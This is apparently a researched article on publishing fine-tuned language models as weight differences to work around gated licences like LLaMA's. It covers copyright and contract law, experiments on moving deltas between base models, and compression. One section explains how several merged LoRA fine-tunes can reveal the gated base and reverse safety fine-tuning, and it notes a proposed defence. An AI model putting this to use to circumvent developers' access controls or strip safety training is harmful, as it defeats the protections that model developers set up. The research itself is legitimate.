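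The method also worked for more extensive training. In *K2*, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) continued training LLaMA on 3.9 billion tokens (pieces of text) from geoscience papers. This was about 0.4% of the trillion tokens in LLaMA's original training, but the training was much longer than Alpaca's. They published the result as a full weight difference, "to comply with the LLaMA model license", and added a LoRA adapter that taught the model to follow instructions. Users applied the full difference first, then the smaller one in the adapter. The project borrowed both the method and the command for applying the full difference from Vicuna.

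K2's weight difference went online in early June, and daven3 (2023) labelled it Apache 2.0 in *k2_fp_delta*. But on GitHub, Deng and colleagues restricted K2 to non-commercial use under LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms. The two are compatible if Apache 2.0 covers only the group's own contribution and the other terms apply to the complete model, but a user who saw only the download page couldn't know that. Like LMSYS, the K2 project later published a complete model, and its instructions now describe the two-part release as the previous version.

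Some developers never used weight differences. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) trained a LoRA adapter for LLaMA in late March and released the model's weights, along with a 4-bit version for ordinary computers. To be runnable, the 4-bit version had to include the base model as well as the adapter, at reduced precision, so it gave users a rough copy of LLaMA. Many developers were cautious about Meta's licence in the spring of 2023, but this project became very popular without such caution. Its repository gained more than 20,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) in a week.

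### Training on an open base instead

Many GPT4All users wanted a model for commercial purposes, but LLaMA's licence forbade commercial use, and releasing the model as a weight difference would not have changed that. Nomic AI, the company behind GPT4All, therefore repeated the training on GPT-J, an older model whose licence allowed commercial use, and called the result GPT4All-J. It could publish this model whole, without asking users to obtain anything from Meta.

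Repeating the training was cheap. Anand and colleagues put the cost of training the original GPT4All at about $100 for eight hours of computing, after roughly $1,300 of development, including the data. The real cost was a weaker base. They tested their models on seven sets of reasoning questions:

| Model | Base | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | | 58.4 |
| GPT4All-J, first version | GPT-J | 58.2 |
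| LLaMA 7B | | 61.0 |
| GPT4All, original | LLaMA 7B | 60.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | | 63.0 |
| GPT4All-Snoozy | LLaMA 13B | 65.3 |

In the first two pairs, fine-tuning lowered the score slightly, so nearly all of the gap between GPT4All-J and the original GPT4All already existed between their base models, GPT-J and LLaMA. These tests measure reasoning, not how well a model holds a conversation, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT4All-J did not beat other leading open models, so Nomic returned to LLaMA for its next model, Snoozy, this time using the 13-billion-parameter version, and accepted the licence it had avoided by using GPT-J.

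LMSYS found a larger gap in June. It used GPT-4 to grade models' answers to 80 multi-part questions on a scale of ten. Vicuna-33B scored 7.12 and Vicuna-7B scored 6.00. MPT-30B-Instruct, the best model with downloadable weights and a licence that allowed commercial use, scored 5.22. The exact scores deserve some caution because LMSYS made both Vicuna and the benchmark, but it is hard to dismiss a seven-billion-weight model beating one four times its size.

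Many groups put up with weight differences and checksums, when they could have avoided Meta's terms altogether, because in the spring of 2023 LLaMA was better than the freely available models. The advantage did not last. By August, Nomic's version of Falcon, a newer openly licensed model, averaged 65.2 on the reasoning tests, level with Snoozy, whose LLaMA base had nearly twice as many weights.

Changing the base model addressed only one of the restrictions on Alpaca. Nomic had collected its training data from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and used the same approach for GPT4All-J. Taori and colleagues had cited OpenAI's ban on developing competing models as a separate reason to forbid commercial use of Alpaca, and that reason applied regardless of the base model.

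### Did the differences make any difference?

The case for releasing weight differences is that it let people who wanted to respect Meta's terms do so. The researchers who applied through the form to use Vicuna are a documented example. If LMSYS had published complete weights from the start, these researchers could have used the model without identifying themselves to Meta or agreeing to its terms. Other users, at universities and companies whose lawyers they had to satisfy, presumably followed the terms too, though nobody seems to have counted them.

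Defenders could add that a developer is responsible only for what it distributes. LMSYS did not leak LLaMA, and withholding Vicuna would not have removed the torrent. This is a fair defence of Stanford, LMSYS in its first months, and Stability AI. It is harder to defend OpenAssistant this way, because it linked to an unofficial copy of the base model, or a guide that told people to look for LLaMA on the internet.

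One argument against releasing weight differences is that they kept out nobody who was willing to ignore the terms. From 12 April, such a person could run Vicuna 1.1 without the leaked LLaMA files, because TheBloke had uploaded the merged model less than a day after the differences were released.

The practice did exclude cleblainclb, at least for a time, because cleblainclb had asked permission and was waiting for an answer. It also created difficulties for people whose computers had too little memory to add the difference to the original weights or, in OpenAssistant's case, ran Windows. These obstacles were unrelated to whether a person was likely to misuse the model.

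The developers probably benefited most. After Meta's takedowns in March 2023, a complete fine-tuned model would have looked much like another copy to remove. Releasing only the weight difference let LMSYS and Stanford publish without waiting for Meta's guidance and gave them an answer if Meta complained. That protection mattered only while complaints seemed likely. TheBloke's merged Vicuna was still online in June, which gave LMSYS good reason to think the risk had fallen.

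## Copyright and contract: does a licence reach a weight difference?

Developers who released weight differences in 2023 assumed that Meta had legal rights in LLaMA's weights and that a file of changes would not infringe them. No American court appears to have ruled on either point. Meta could have relied on copyright or contract. If copyright protects weights, it binds everyone, including people who have never seen the licence. A contract can cover almost anything, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

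### Does copyright protect weights?

Henderson and Lemley (2025) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases" under American law, mainly because copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office said in March 2023 that, for material made with AI, this means a person must have exercised "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its elements. Someone who types a request into an image generator is like a client instructing an artist, and doesn't become the author of the picture.

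Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think the same reasoning applies to training. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process then sets billions of weights, so nobody at Meta decided that a particular weight should be 0.50.

Weights are also functional. They exist to turn inputs into outputs, and it is hard to point to anything in them that does not serve this purpose. Congress excluded procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from copyright, however they are written down.

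The best argument for copyright protection is that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. Few people can read object code, yet copying it wholesale infringes copyright, as a federal appeals court held in Apple's 1983 case against a rival computer maker. Weights are also an unreadable file that makes a computer do something, and users copy them whole. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no human-written original.

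That reply is convincing for a model trained on text from all over the web. It is less convincing when a fine-tuner wrote every training example personally, because the fine-tuner could at least point to human expression as the cause of the changes. An OpenAI model wrote the examples for Alpaca, so Stanford could not make this argument, and its claim to own and license the weight difference was no stronger than Meta's claim to own LLaMA.

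A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation. A person who selects and arranges other people's material can hold copyright in the selection, if it is creative enough. But most developers gather and filter their data automatically, and Henderson and Lemley do not think that taking everything available on the internet counts as a creative choice. A carefully chosen dataset would give its owner rights in the dataset, but those rights would not necessarily extend to a model trained on it.

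Meta's takedown of the llama-dl repository in March 2023 could have tested all this. A draft of the counter-notice, which a chatbot seems to have written on request, gives four reasons why LLaMA has no copyright:

- Most of the training data was in the public domain. This confuses "public domain" with "publicly available". Anyone can read a newspaper's website, but the newspaper still owns the articles. In any case, the point bears on whether Meta infringed other people's rights, and says little about whether it has rights of its own.
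- Neural networks learn facts and ideas, which nobody can own. This is true of facts and ideas, but a textbook also consists largely of facts, and its author owns the wording.
- Idea and expression have merged. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there is hardly any other way to express the idea. It fits weights badly. Training the same model twice from different random starting values gives two very different sets of numbers that work about equally well.
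- The model is functional. This is the soundest of the four, and Henderson and Lemley later made the same argument with more care.

Meta never sued, so no judge had to choose among them.

The closest thing to a ruling on a developer's own rights comes from China. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, trained a model that turns photographs of users into cartoon characters, and a company called Yiruike later added a similar effect to its app B612. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, the judges found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, and Yiruike could not show any substantial difference. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under unfair competition law, not copyright law. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model, including its parameters, and that Yiruike had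 used them directly without permission.

This kind of protection depends on how the copier behaves. It easily covers a company that sells a product built on a rival's weights, but it would have to be stretched a good deal to cover a university group that gives away a weight difference for research. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues more generally that weights and "internal parameter updates" fit neither copyright nor patent law. A weight difference is one such update.

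### Is the difference a derivative work?

If an American court decided that copyright protects LLaMA's weights, Meta would have the exclusive right to make derivative works or let others make them. Congress defined a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, film version or abridgment. Read literally, this definition easily covers a weight difference, because the fine-tuner made it from LLaMA.

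Courts read the definition more narrowly. The most relevant decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Meta is based, and several other western states. Its model jury instruction *17.15 Copyright Interests—Derivative Work* requires that the original work be copyrightable and that the new work incorporate it. A complete fine-tuned model would surely pass this test, since most of its weights are nearly the same as the base model's. It is much less clear whether the difference alone would pass. No case deals with a weight difference, so lawyers have to argue by analogy, and the nearest analogies are two old disputes about video games.

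The Ninth Circuit's *Lewis Galoob Toys, Inc. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that players inserted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console. When a player entered a code, the device intercepted a byte of data from the cartridge and substituted another, which could, for example, make a character invincible. The device could change up to three features of a game at once and did not alter the cartridge.

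Nintendo argued that the altered game was a derivative work. The judges disagreed, because a derivative work must incorporate the original in some "concrete or permanent" form, and the Game Genie contained no part of any Nintendo game. It was "useless by itself" and did not reduce demand for the cartridges, since a player needed one to use it. The court contrasted it with a chip that Artic had sold to speed up the arcade game Galaxian. Artic's chip copied most of the original chip and replaced it, and another appeals court had found that it infringed.

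The comparison favours the fine-tuner, because LMSYS's difference file was also useless by itself and did not reduce demand for LLaMA. The complete Vicuna weights that LMSYS published later are more like Artic's chip, because they reproduce nearly all of LLaMA and their users no longer need the original.

The Game Genie's changes disappeared when the player turned off the console, but a user who applies a weight difference usually ends up with a new model saved on disk, and permanence turned out to matter six years later.

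*Micro Star v. FormGen Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 1998) concerned Duke Nukem 3D, a shooting game whose makers encouraged players to design new levels and share them for free. Micro Star downloaded 300 of these levels and sold them on a CD. Each level was a MAP file, which specified what the game should put where but contained no pictures. The game took those from its own art library. The court compared a MAP file to paint-by-numbers instructions, which might call for blue in section 565 but don't supply the paint. The paint corresponded to the art library in the customer's copy of the game.

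Micro Star said it had copied nothing because its files contained no art. The court still held that FormGen, one of the companies behind the game, was likely to win, and ordered a halt to sales until trial. A MAP file described the level "in exact detail", much as sheet music describes a melody, and the court found that description permanent enough. It also found that Micro Star had taken the game's story. The new levels were unauthorised sequels about Duke Nukem, and a book about him would have infringed too, even without pictures. The shared art library only helped to show that the old and new levels looked alike.

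A base developer could compare a weight difference to a MAP file, because it is a permanent file that, combined with the base, exactly determines the fine-tuned model. But the comparison is weaker than it looks. A MAP file specifies what goes where, while a weight difference specifies only how much to change the base's weights, so no one can tell what the result will be without the base.

One of the judges' own examples in *Micro Star* comes closer. They imagined a "Pink Screener", a sheet of pink cellophane that people put in front of a television to make everything look pinker. The sheet does not infringe, and neither does the pink picture on the screen, but a person who films that picture has made an infringing derivative work. On this comparison the difference is the cellophane and the merged model is the film. (The comparison is not perfect, since the cellophane works with any programme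 and a fine-tuner calculates a difference for one particular base.)

The weight difference also seems to have no equivalent of Duke Nukem's story, with its setting, plot and hero. It is a list of 6.7 billion small numbers, and nobody who looked through it would recognise LLaMA. It does have the same layout as LLaMA, with blocks of the same shapes in the same order, and the structure of a computer program can sometimes be protectable. But layout is about as functional as anything in a model, and Meta itself had put the code for LLaMA's architecture online.

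The Ninth Circuit narrowed the test again in *Oracle International Corporation v. Rimini Street, Inc* (2024). Rimini Street maintains Oracle's business software for Oracle's customers and writes updates for it. Rimini said that thousands of its update files contained no Oracle code but worked only with Oracle's PeopleSoft program. The trial judge had held that this dependence was enough to make them derivative works. The appeals court held that a file that works only with the original program, or that extends or modifies it, is not derivative unless it "substantially incorporate[s]" protected material, either by copying it directly or by imitating something like its structure. The court sent the case back, so some of Rimini's files could still be found to infringe.

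They also reinterpreted both earlier cases to fit. They said the Game Genie was lawful because it contained no part of a game, putting less weight on how long its effects lasted, and that the Duke Nukem levels infringed because they copied the story. This reading helps people who publish weight differences a great deal. If dependence on the base model does not prove infringement and permanence matters less, the main question is whether the file contains any of LLaMA. A plain subtraction seems not to, since the base weights cannot be worked out from its entries.

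A licence could reach parts of a release that the fine-tuner published whole rather than as differences, such as an enlarged token embedding. The few unmasked bytes at the end of an OpenAssistant file might raise the same problem, though a court would probably find so small a fragment trivial.

Meta could answer that an encrypted film also looks like noise, but is still a copy of the film because anyone with the key can watch it. OpenAssistant's exclusive-or method even resembles a standard form of encryption, with LLaMA as the key. On this view, LMSYS distributed all of Vicuna in encrypted form. This is a serious argument, and the cases above do not refute it. But the key to an encrypted film is a short string of characters that contributes nothing to the film, and all of the studio's work is in the encrypted file. With a weight difference, the key is Meta's own work, and the distributed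 file holds what the fine-tuner added.

### Responsibility for what users do

Users make the merged model, which is the file that clearly incorporates the base. A base developer could therefore accuse the fine-tuner of helping users to infringe, as Nintendo accused the maker of the Game Genie. This claim works only if the users infringe. Researchers whom Meta had approved did not infringe, because they were allowed to make derivatives for non-commercial research. The judges in the Game Genie case, *Galoob*, added that families who altered games at home for fun were making fair use of them, even if the results were derivative works. Hobbyists who merged Vicuna might say the same, but those families had paid for their cartridges. Someone who started from the leaked LLaMA would have a much weaker defence, and so would a developer who directed people to an unofficial copy, as OpenAssistant did.

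Claims of this sort may also be getting harder to win in general. Copyhype (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's decision in Cox v. Sony has unsettled the law on liability for other people's infringements, and quotes lawyers who expect copyright owners to rely more on direct claims. To win a direct claim, a copyright owner would have to show that the difference file itself infringes, which is the harder case to make.

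Releasing only a weight difference does not protect a fine-tuner who had no right to use the base model. The copyright owner controls the making of derivative works as well as their publication, and every fine-tuner has a complete modified model on disk before subtracting the base weights. If copyright applies at all, a group that trained on the leaked weights would therefore have infringed before releasing anything.

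### Songs inside the weights

Two recent German judgments address a different question from whether weights themselves fall under copyright. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine authors. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court treated the models' parameters as a reproduction even though they store the words only as probability values.

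The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, over six musical works. Suno argued that its weights contained learned patterns, not copies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court answered that a work need only be fixed in the parameters so that technical means can make it perceptible. The judges inferred that the parameters contained the songs because the outputs were too similar to the originals, for too long, to be chance. Their order, published on Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2026), bars Suno from reproducing the songs in Germany by storing them as parameters in its models.

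Neither judgment was final in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI case was under appeal (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026), and RAUE (2026), the firm that represented GEMA, said the Suno ruling could still change. The High Court in London took the opposite view when it rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, holding that a model is not an "infringing copy" (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*).

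All three cases concern the rights of people whose work was in the training data. A songwriter can own a song that a model has memorised without anyone owning the model, just as photocopying a novel gives no rights to the person who copies it. The Munich rulings therefore do not support a claim by Meta over LLaMA.

If a base model has memorised songs, a developer who publishes a complete fine-tuned version in Germany may be distributing those songs too. Publishing only the weight difference could avoid this, because the songs would stay in the base model. It would not help if the fine-tuner had trained on the songs, because the difference would then contain the changes that allow the model to reproduce them. These are guesses about how the Munich court would reason, since neither case involved a weight difference.

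### Who has agreed to the terms?

If a copyright claim fails, the base developer can still rely on the contract, which can cover more than copyright does. For example, Meta and a fine-tuner can agree that a weight difference counts as a derivative, even if a court would not consider it one under copyright law.

The 2023 LLaMA agreement and Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 all use the term "derivative works" without defining it, although the latter two also mention "modifications". A judge would probably turn to copyright law for the term's meaning, and so to the incorporation test from the Oracle case. Meeker (2025), in *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software*, sees the same difficulty for version 2 of the GPL, a widely used open-source licence that relies on the term to control code combined with the licensed program. When courts narrow the legal meaning, every licence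 that borrowed it covers less. Llama 3's licence also sets separate conditions for anyone who uses the materials to fine-tune an AI model and then distributes that model, but it is unclear whether a file that cannot run alone is an "AI model".

Other developers wrote their own definitions. The 2022 OpenRAIL licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion covers all modifications to the model, works based on it, and other models trained to imitate it, even if only from its outputs. Google's April 2024 terms for its Gemma models are almost the same on this point. It is hard to deny that a weight difference consists of modifications, even though it is not another model. Of the licences compared here, these two are the most likely to cover a file that is useless without the base model.

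By then, though, being covered by the licence was less restrictive than people had feared with LLaMA. OpenRAIL, Gemma and the later Llama licences all allow users to publish derivatives, including complete models, as long as they pass on the terms. A fine-tuner would therefore gain little by releasing only the difference, and would arguably have to attach the same restrictions to it.

These terms are hard to enforce because they bind only the fine-tuner and users who accepted them to get the base model. They do not bind someone who found the base model and the weight difference elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." American courts have sometimes let the terms that come with a piece of software bind whoever opens it next. But the terms need some property to attach to, and there may be none if no one owns the weights.

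Open-source licences usually rely on copyright for enforcement. A user who ignores the conditions loses permission to copy the work, and then infringes by copying it. If there is no copyright in weights, the user never needed permission, so breaking the conditions is not infringement. The American law against breaking digital locks would not help either, because it protects only copyrighted works. Even if that law treated a download gate as a lock, a person who takes a leaked copy from a torrent has not broken it.

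A contract claim against someone who did sign the licence may also fail, because federal copyright law overrides state contract law where the contract would in effect create a private copyright. Courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on competing with the developer are the most likely to be overridden and bans on harmful uses the least likely. LLaMA's ban on commercial use is closer to a ban on competing, since it shuts out competitors even if they would pay.

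According to Henderson and Lemley, no model developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its terms by 2025, and the most severe consequence for users had been a suspended account. Companies that trained on scraped websites have a reason not to sue, because a win would also strengthen the terms of the sites they scraped.

Henderson and Lemley note that researchers regularly re-upload models under different licences, even when they shouldn't. One example is the merged Vicuna that somebody labelled Apache 2.0. A company that downloaded this copy in good faith had promised Meta nothing, so Meta would have needed a copyright in LLaMA's weights to stop the company from using it.

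## Experiments on whether a difference stays tied to its base

A licence may not bind someone who finds both a base model and a weight difference on the open web. The remaining restraint is technical, because the difference is supposed to be useless without its base. This depends on four conditions, two of which researchers can test: that the difference does not work on another, ungated base, and that published files do not reveal the gated base. Researchers have tested both, usually for other reasons, such as saving money on training or storage.

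### Adding a difference to another base

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, wanted a chatbot that spoke Traditional Chinese. Meta had published Llama 2 both as a plain base model and as a chat model, which it had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Repeating that training in Chinese would have been expensive. They instead trained the base further on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text and then added Meta's own changes:

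Chinese chat model = Chinese-trained base + (Llama 2 Chat − Llama 2)

The difference in brackets belongs to the original Llama 2, but they added it to a base whose weights had since moved.

Adding Meta's difference worked well. GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 translated questions on a scale of ten. The Chinese-trained model with 13 billion weights scored 7.03 with the difference and 6.13 when the group instead fine-tuned it on about 80,000 Chinese examples. It scored 7.37 with both. The difference also carried over some of Meta's safety training. On test prompts about insults, the fine-tuned Chinese model gave unsafe answers 66% of the time, which fell to 7.5% after the group added the difference.

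Differences from other developers' fine-tunes of Llama 2 worked about as well as Meta's. Huang and colleagues also took the difference for Mistral's chat model and added it to Breeze, a Mistral model with further training in Traditional Chinese. Breeze has a different vocabulary, so its tables for converting between text and numbers did not match the size of Mistral's. The researchers left those tables out and halved the rest of the difference. The resulting model scored 7.77, higher than Breeze's own chat version (7.34).

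The scores call for some caution because no people graded the answers. Some of the combined models also gave answers in English instead of Chinese, and one used Chinese in only 21% of its answers to the safety prompts. Halving the weight difference fixed the language problem but lowered that model's score for following instructions from 7.07 to 4.61.

Developers have since adopted the method. *EstLLM* (2026) applies it to an Estonian version of Llama, and *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses it to transfer a reasoning model's training to a Japanese model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports mixed results with Alibaba's Qwen3. The combined model with 8 billion weights scored 3.18% above its donor, the official model that supplied the difference. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, still worked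 but scored 2.55% below its donor.

In these cases the new base was a descendant of the old one. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved differences between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. They wanted to avoid repeating fine-tuning whenever a new version came out. But their results can also answer a question about control, namely how much somebody loses if they can only get Llama 3.0 and apply a difference published for Llama 3.1 to it.

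| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.0 alone | Llama 3.0 + difference made for 3.1 | Llama 3.1 + the same difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 34.5 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.3 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| School science (ARC) | 79.7 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.7 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.3 | 25.9 | 31.3 |

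The last column shows Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct, which is what a user with the right base would get. A user with the wrong base gets about 90% of the improvement on following instructions and school mathematics, but only 40% on graduate-level science.

Moving the difference the other way, from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, barely lowers test scores. Llama 3.1 with the difference made for Llama 3.0 matched or beat Llama 3.0 Instruct on five of the six tests.

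Meta's instruction training is much larger than most fine-tuning, but a smaller project gave a similar result. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8 to 43.2. Adding the resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised its score from 27.7 to the same 43.2. The method also helped with Malagasy, but less. It did not help with Sinhala, which Llama 3.1 Instruct already handled better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 model did.

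### When transfer fails

Adding two files makes sense only if the numbers in the same position serve the same function. If two models started from different random values, a weight in one has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in the other, even if the models have identical architectures and similar abilities. Models with a common origin start with weights that correspond by position, but further training can weaken that correspondence.

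Lin and colleagues measured this with OLMo 2, whose developers published copies from several points in training. They took five copies of the 7-billion-weight version, three from the long first stage on general web text and two from a short second stage on higher-quality and specialist material. They fine-tuned each copy on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the differences from the other four copies to the final one.

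| Difference added to the final copy | School mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| From the middle of the second stage | 77.1 |
| From the end of the first stage | 70.3 |
| From step 600,000 of the first stage | 17.3 |
| From step 300,000 of the first stage | 19.6 |

Fine-tuning the final copy directly gave 75.5, slightly less than adding the difference from the nearest copy. The differences from the two earliest copies seriously damaged performance even though all five copies came from a single training run, so a common ancestor does not guarantee that a difference will transfer.

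Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two bases are linearly connected, meaning that models whose weights lie on a straight line between theirs also perform well. The new base must also be capable enough to use the changes. The earliest copy scored 13.2 by itself and at most 19.0 with a transferred difference, whereas fine-tuning it directly gave 45.1.

More training can fix a bad match between a difference and a base. After further fine-tuning on the mathematics examples, the combination that had scored 17.3 reached 78.7. But someone with suitable training data could do nearly as well by fine-tuning an ungated base directly, so this is a weak reason to worry about published differences.

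None of these experiments added a difference to an unrelated model, and nothing in them suggests that this would work. Someone without access to a gated base would therefore probably need a closely related model that is openly available. Popular bases often have one, because the licences for Llama 2 and later versions let people publish complete derivatives. A derivative can serve as the new base even if its developer has already fine-tuned it for something else, since Huang and colleagues got their best results by adding Meta's difference to models that they or others had fine-tuned in Chinese.

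### Recovering a gated base from its fine-tunes

A plain subtraction of weights or an unmerged adapter reveals little about the base model. Releasing complete fine-tuned models is riskier because each one contains the base with some changes added. If the changes are simple enough, someone with several of these models can recover the base, even when nobody has published a weight difference for any of them.

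Suppose several developers fine-tune the same gated model with LoRA, merge their adapters into it and publish the results. For each matrix that the adapters changed,

published matrix = base matrix + low-rank change

Each published model adds a different low-rank change to the same base matrix. The base can't be identified from one model alone, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from that model gives another candidate. Several models leave far fewer candidates, because the base must differ from every one of them by a low-rank matrix. A low-rank change has millions of entries but is determined by far fewer numbers, so a wrong candidate is very unlikely to meet this condition for every model at once.

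Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this works on real models. They used three bases that were already public, so that they could check their answers:

| Base | What it does | Merged fine-tunes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Classifies images | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Generates images | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | Generates text | 8 to 12 |

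The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from Civitai, a website where hobbyists share image models, so the method worked on models that the researchers had not trained for the purpose. The recovered weights were typically off by about a billionth. Averaging the five fine-tunes left errors of nearly 0.0002, more than 100,000 times as large. Recovering Mistral took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

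A developer may fine-tune a model to make it safer and withhold the original for that reason, so recovering the base can matter even though a complete fine-tuned model is already close enough to it for many purposes. Horwitz and colleagues could undo such training in Mistral almost exactly. An accurate copy of the base would also let people use every difference and adapter published for it. The recovery only has to deal with the matrices that the adapters changed, because a merged model contains the base's weights everywhere else.

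The main limit is that the changes must be low-rank. Horwitz and colleagues left full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, as an open and probably harder problem. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report in *BitDelta* that fewer than 20% of 2,307 language models on a public leaderboard were described as using only LoRA, which suggests that this limit excludes most models. They also found that the difference between Llama 2 and a later, fully fine-tuned version of Vicuna was far from low-rank. Still, 20% of 2,307 is about 460 models, and an attacker needs only about a dozen from the same base.

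*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) notes that storing weights in bf16, a common 16-bit format, rounds away some small updates. A merged model in this format is then no longer exactly the base plus a low-rank change, so rounding would probably also make the recovered base less accurate.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *LoREnc* and tested it against the same recovery method on the same Stable Diffusion fine-tunes. Their defence removes the strongest components from each matrix of the base and moves them into the adapters of authorised users. Stable Diffusion produced meaningless images without an authorised adapter but worked as before with one, using less than 1% more computation. The recovery method defeated two simpler protections but could not restore the original weights when this defence was used.

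An attacker with training data can still repair some of the damage. On a measure of how well images match their captions, the original model scored 0.267 and the stripped one 0.118. Fine-tuning on 100,000 samples raised the stripped model's score to 0.231. Ahn and colleagues describe their protection as practical resistance, not a formal guarantee. It also needs secure hardware to hold the keys that unlock the adapters, which could suit a model inside a phone app but not one that people download to their own computers to modify. It can't protect a base that its developer has already released in full.

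### Smaller difference files

The weight differences released in 2023 were at least as large as the models they replaced. Liu and colleagues showed in early 2024 that a much smaller file was often enough. Their method, BitDelta, stores only whether each weight went up or down and one step size for each matrix. If fine-tuning changed three weights by 0.02, 0 and −0.03, the average size of the change is 0.0167. The user adds 0.0167 to the first weight and subtracts it from the other two, because the method treats zero as a decrease. Base weights of 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 become about 0.517, −0.217 and 0.083, compared with true fine-tuned weights of 0.52, −0.20 and 0.07. A short calibration on 800 samples of ordinary text then adjusts the step sizes.

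This method is crude, but it kept most of what fine-tuning had added. The scores of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights fell from 22.7% to 20.2% on school mathematics and from 6.56 to 6.47 out of ten in conversation. Its file shrank from 13.48 GB to 1.24 GB, and the file for the version with 70 billion weights shrank from 138 GB to 9 GB.

*Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, from December 2025, refines the method by giving each row or column its own step size. For Llama-3.1-8B the file is about 3 GB, 5.24 times smaller than the full weights. Applying it to the base took 0.80 seconds, compared with 2.08 seconds to load the complete fine-tuned model. The compressed model averaged 70.2% on five tests and the uncompressed one 69.3%, but discarding information is unlikely to have made the model better. As Liu and colleagues had pointed out, a base model does well on tests like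 these without any fine-tuning, so the scores are poor evidence that the method preserves what fine-tuning added.

Eight billion single bits take up only 1 GB of the file. Most of the other 2 GB is probably the model's vocabulary tables, which the method does not compress. Publishing those tables whole would disclose part of the gated base, as with an enlarged token embedding, though nobody could run a model from the tables alone.

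One bit per weight is too little for heavily fine-tuned models. *D-QRELO*, from April 2026, compares Llama 3.1 after training on 100,000 examples and on 14 million. The larger dataset made the average change in a weight more than four times as big, and bigger changes are harder to compress. On a version of Qwen3 with extensive reasoning training, BitDelta cut the score on a mathematics competition from 45.6% to 8.1%, barely above the base model's 7.8%. *D-QRELO*'s method adds a low-rank correction to the one-bit file. With it, the model scored 42.3% using a difference one-eighth of full size.

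Compressed differences save so much space that fine-tuners have a reason to publish them apart from licences, and users have a reason to download the base only once. This helps the developer of a gated base in one way, because people who want the fine-tunes still need the base, and many will get it from the official page. But once users have passed the gate, they can collect new fine-tunes at about a gigabyte each, and the developer cannot stop them by withdrawing approval. Small files are also easier to copy and to host again after a takedown. Jiang and colleagues achieved 512-fold compression of the difference for a mathematics model with 70 billion weights, with some loss of accuracy. That ratio would reduce 140 GB to less than 300 MB.

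The base can also be stored at lower precision. Liu and colleagues added their one-bit difference to compressed copies of Llama 2. With a 4-bit base, the chat model still scored 19.9% on school mathematics and 6.02 in conversation. The scores dropped sharply only at 2 bits, to 9.7% and 4.96. A user therefore doesn't need an exact copy of the official weights, because an unofficial 4-bit copy, about 3.4 GB for this model, is good enough for many purposes.

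### Which releases stay tied to their base

The condition that a difference must not work on an ungated base is the weaker of the two. It fails for ordinary subtractions whenever a close relative of the gated model is openly available, such as a neighbouring version, a model with further training in another language, a complete fine-tune or a low-precision copy. It should fail for adapters too, since an adapter is a compact difference, though the transfer experiments described here used full-size differences. The condition still holds when the gated model has no openly available close relatives, and for exclusive-or files like OpenAssistant's, which need an exact copy of the base. Heavy compression may make transfer less reliable, because it adds to the errors from using the wrong base.

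The condition that published files must not disclose the base holds up better. Plain subtractions and unmerged adapters still meet it, as long as the fine-tuner does not include whole tables from the model. It fails when about five to a dozen developers publish complete, merged LoRA fine-tunes of the same base. This could easily happen by accident with a popular gated model, without any of them breaking the licence, and a fine-tuner who published only a difference could not prevent it.

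## Adapters for gated models: the method in use today

Hobbyists now publish far more weight differences than anyone did in 2023, in the form of adapters, though few of them would use the term "weight differences". Each adapter works only with a particular base model, and some popular base models are gated.

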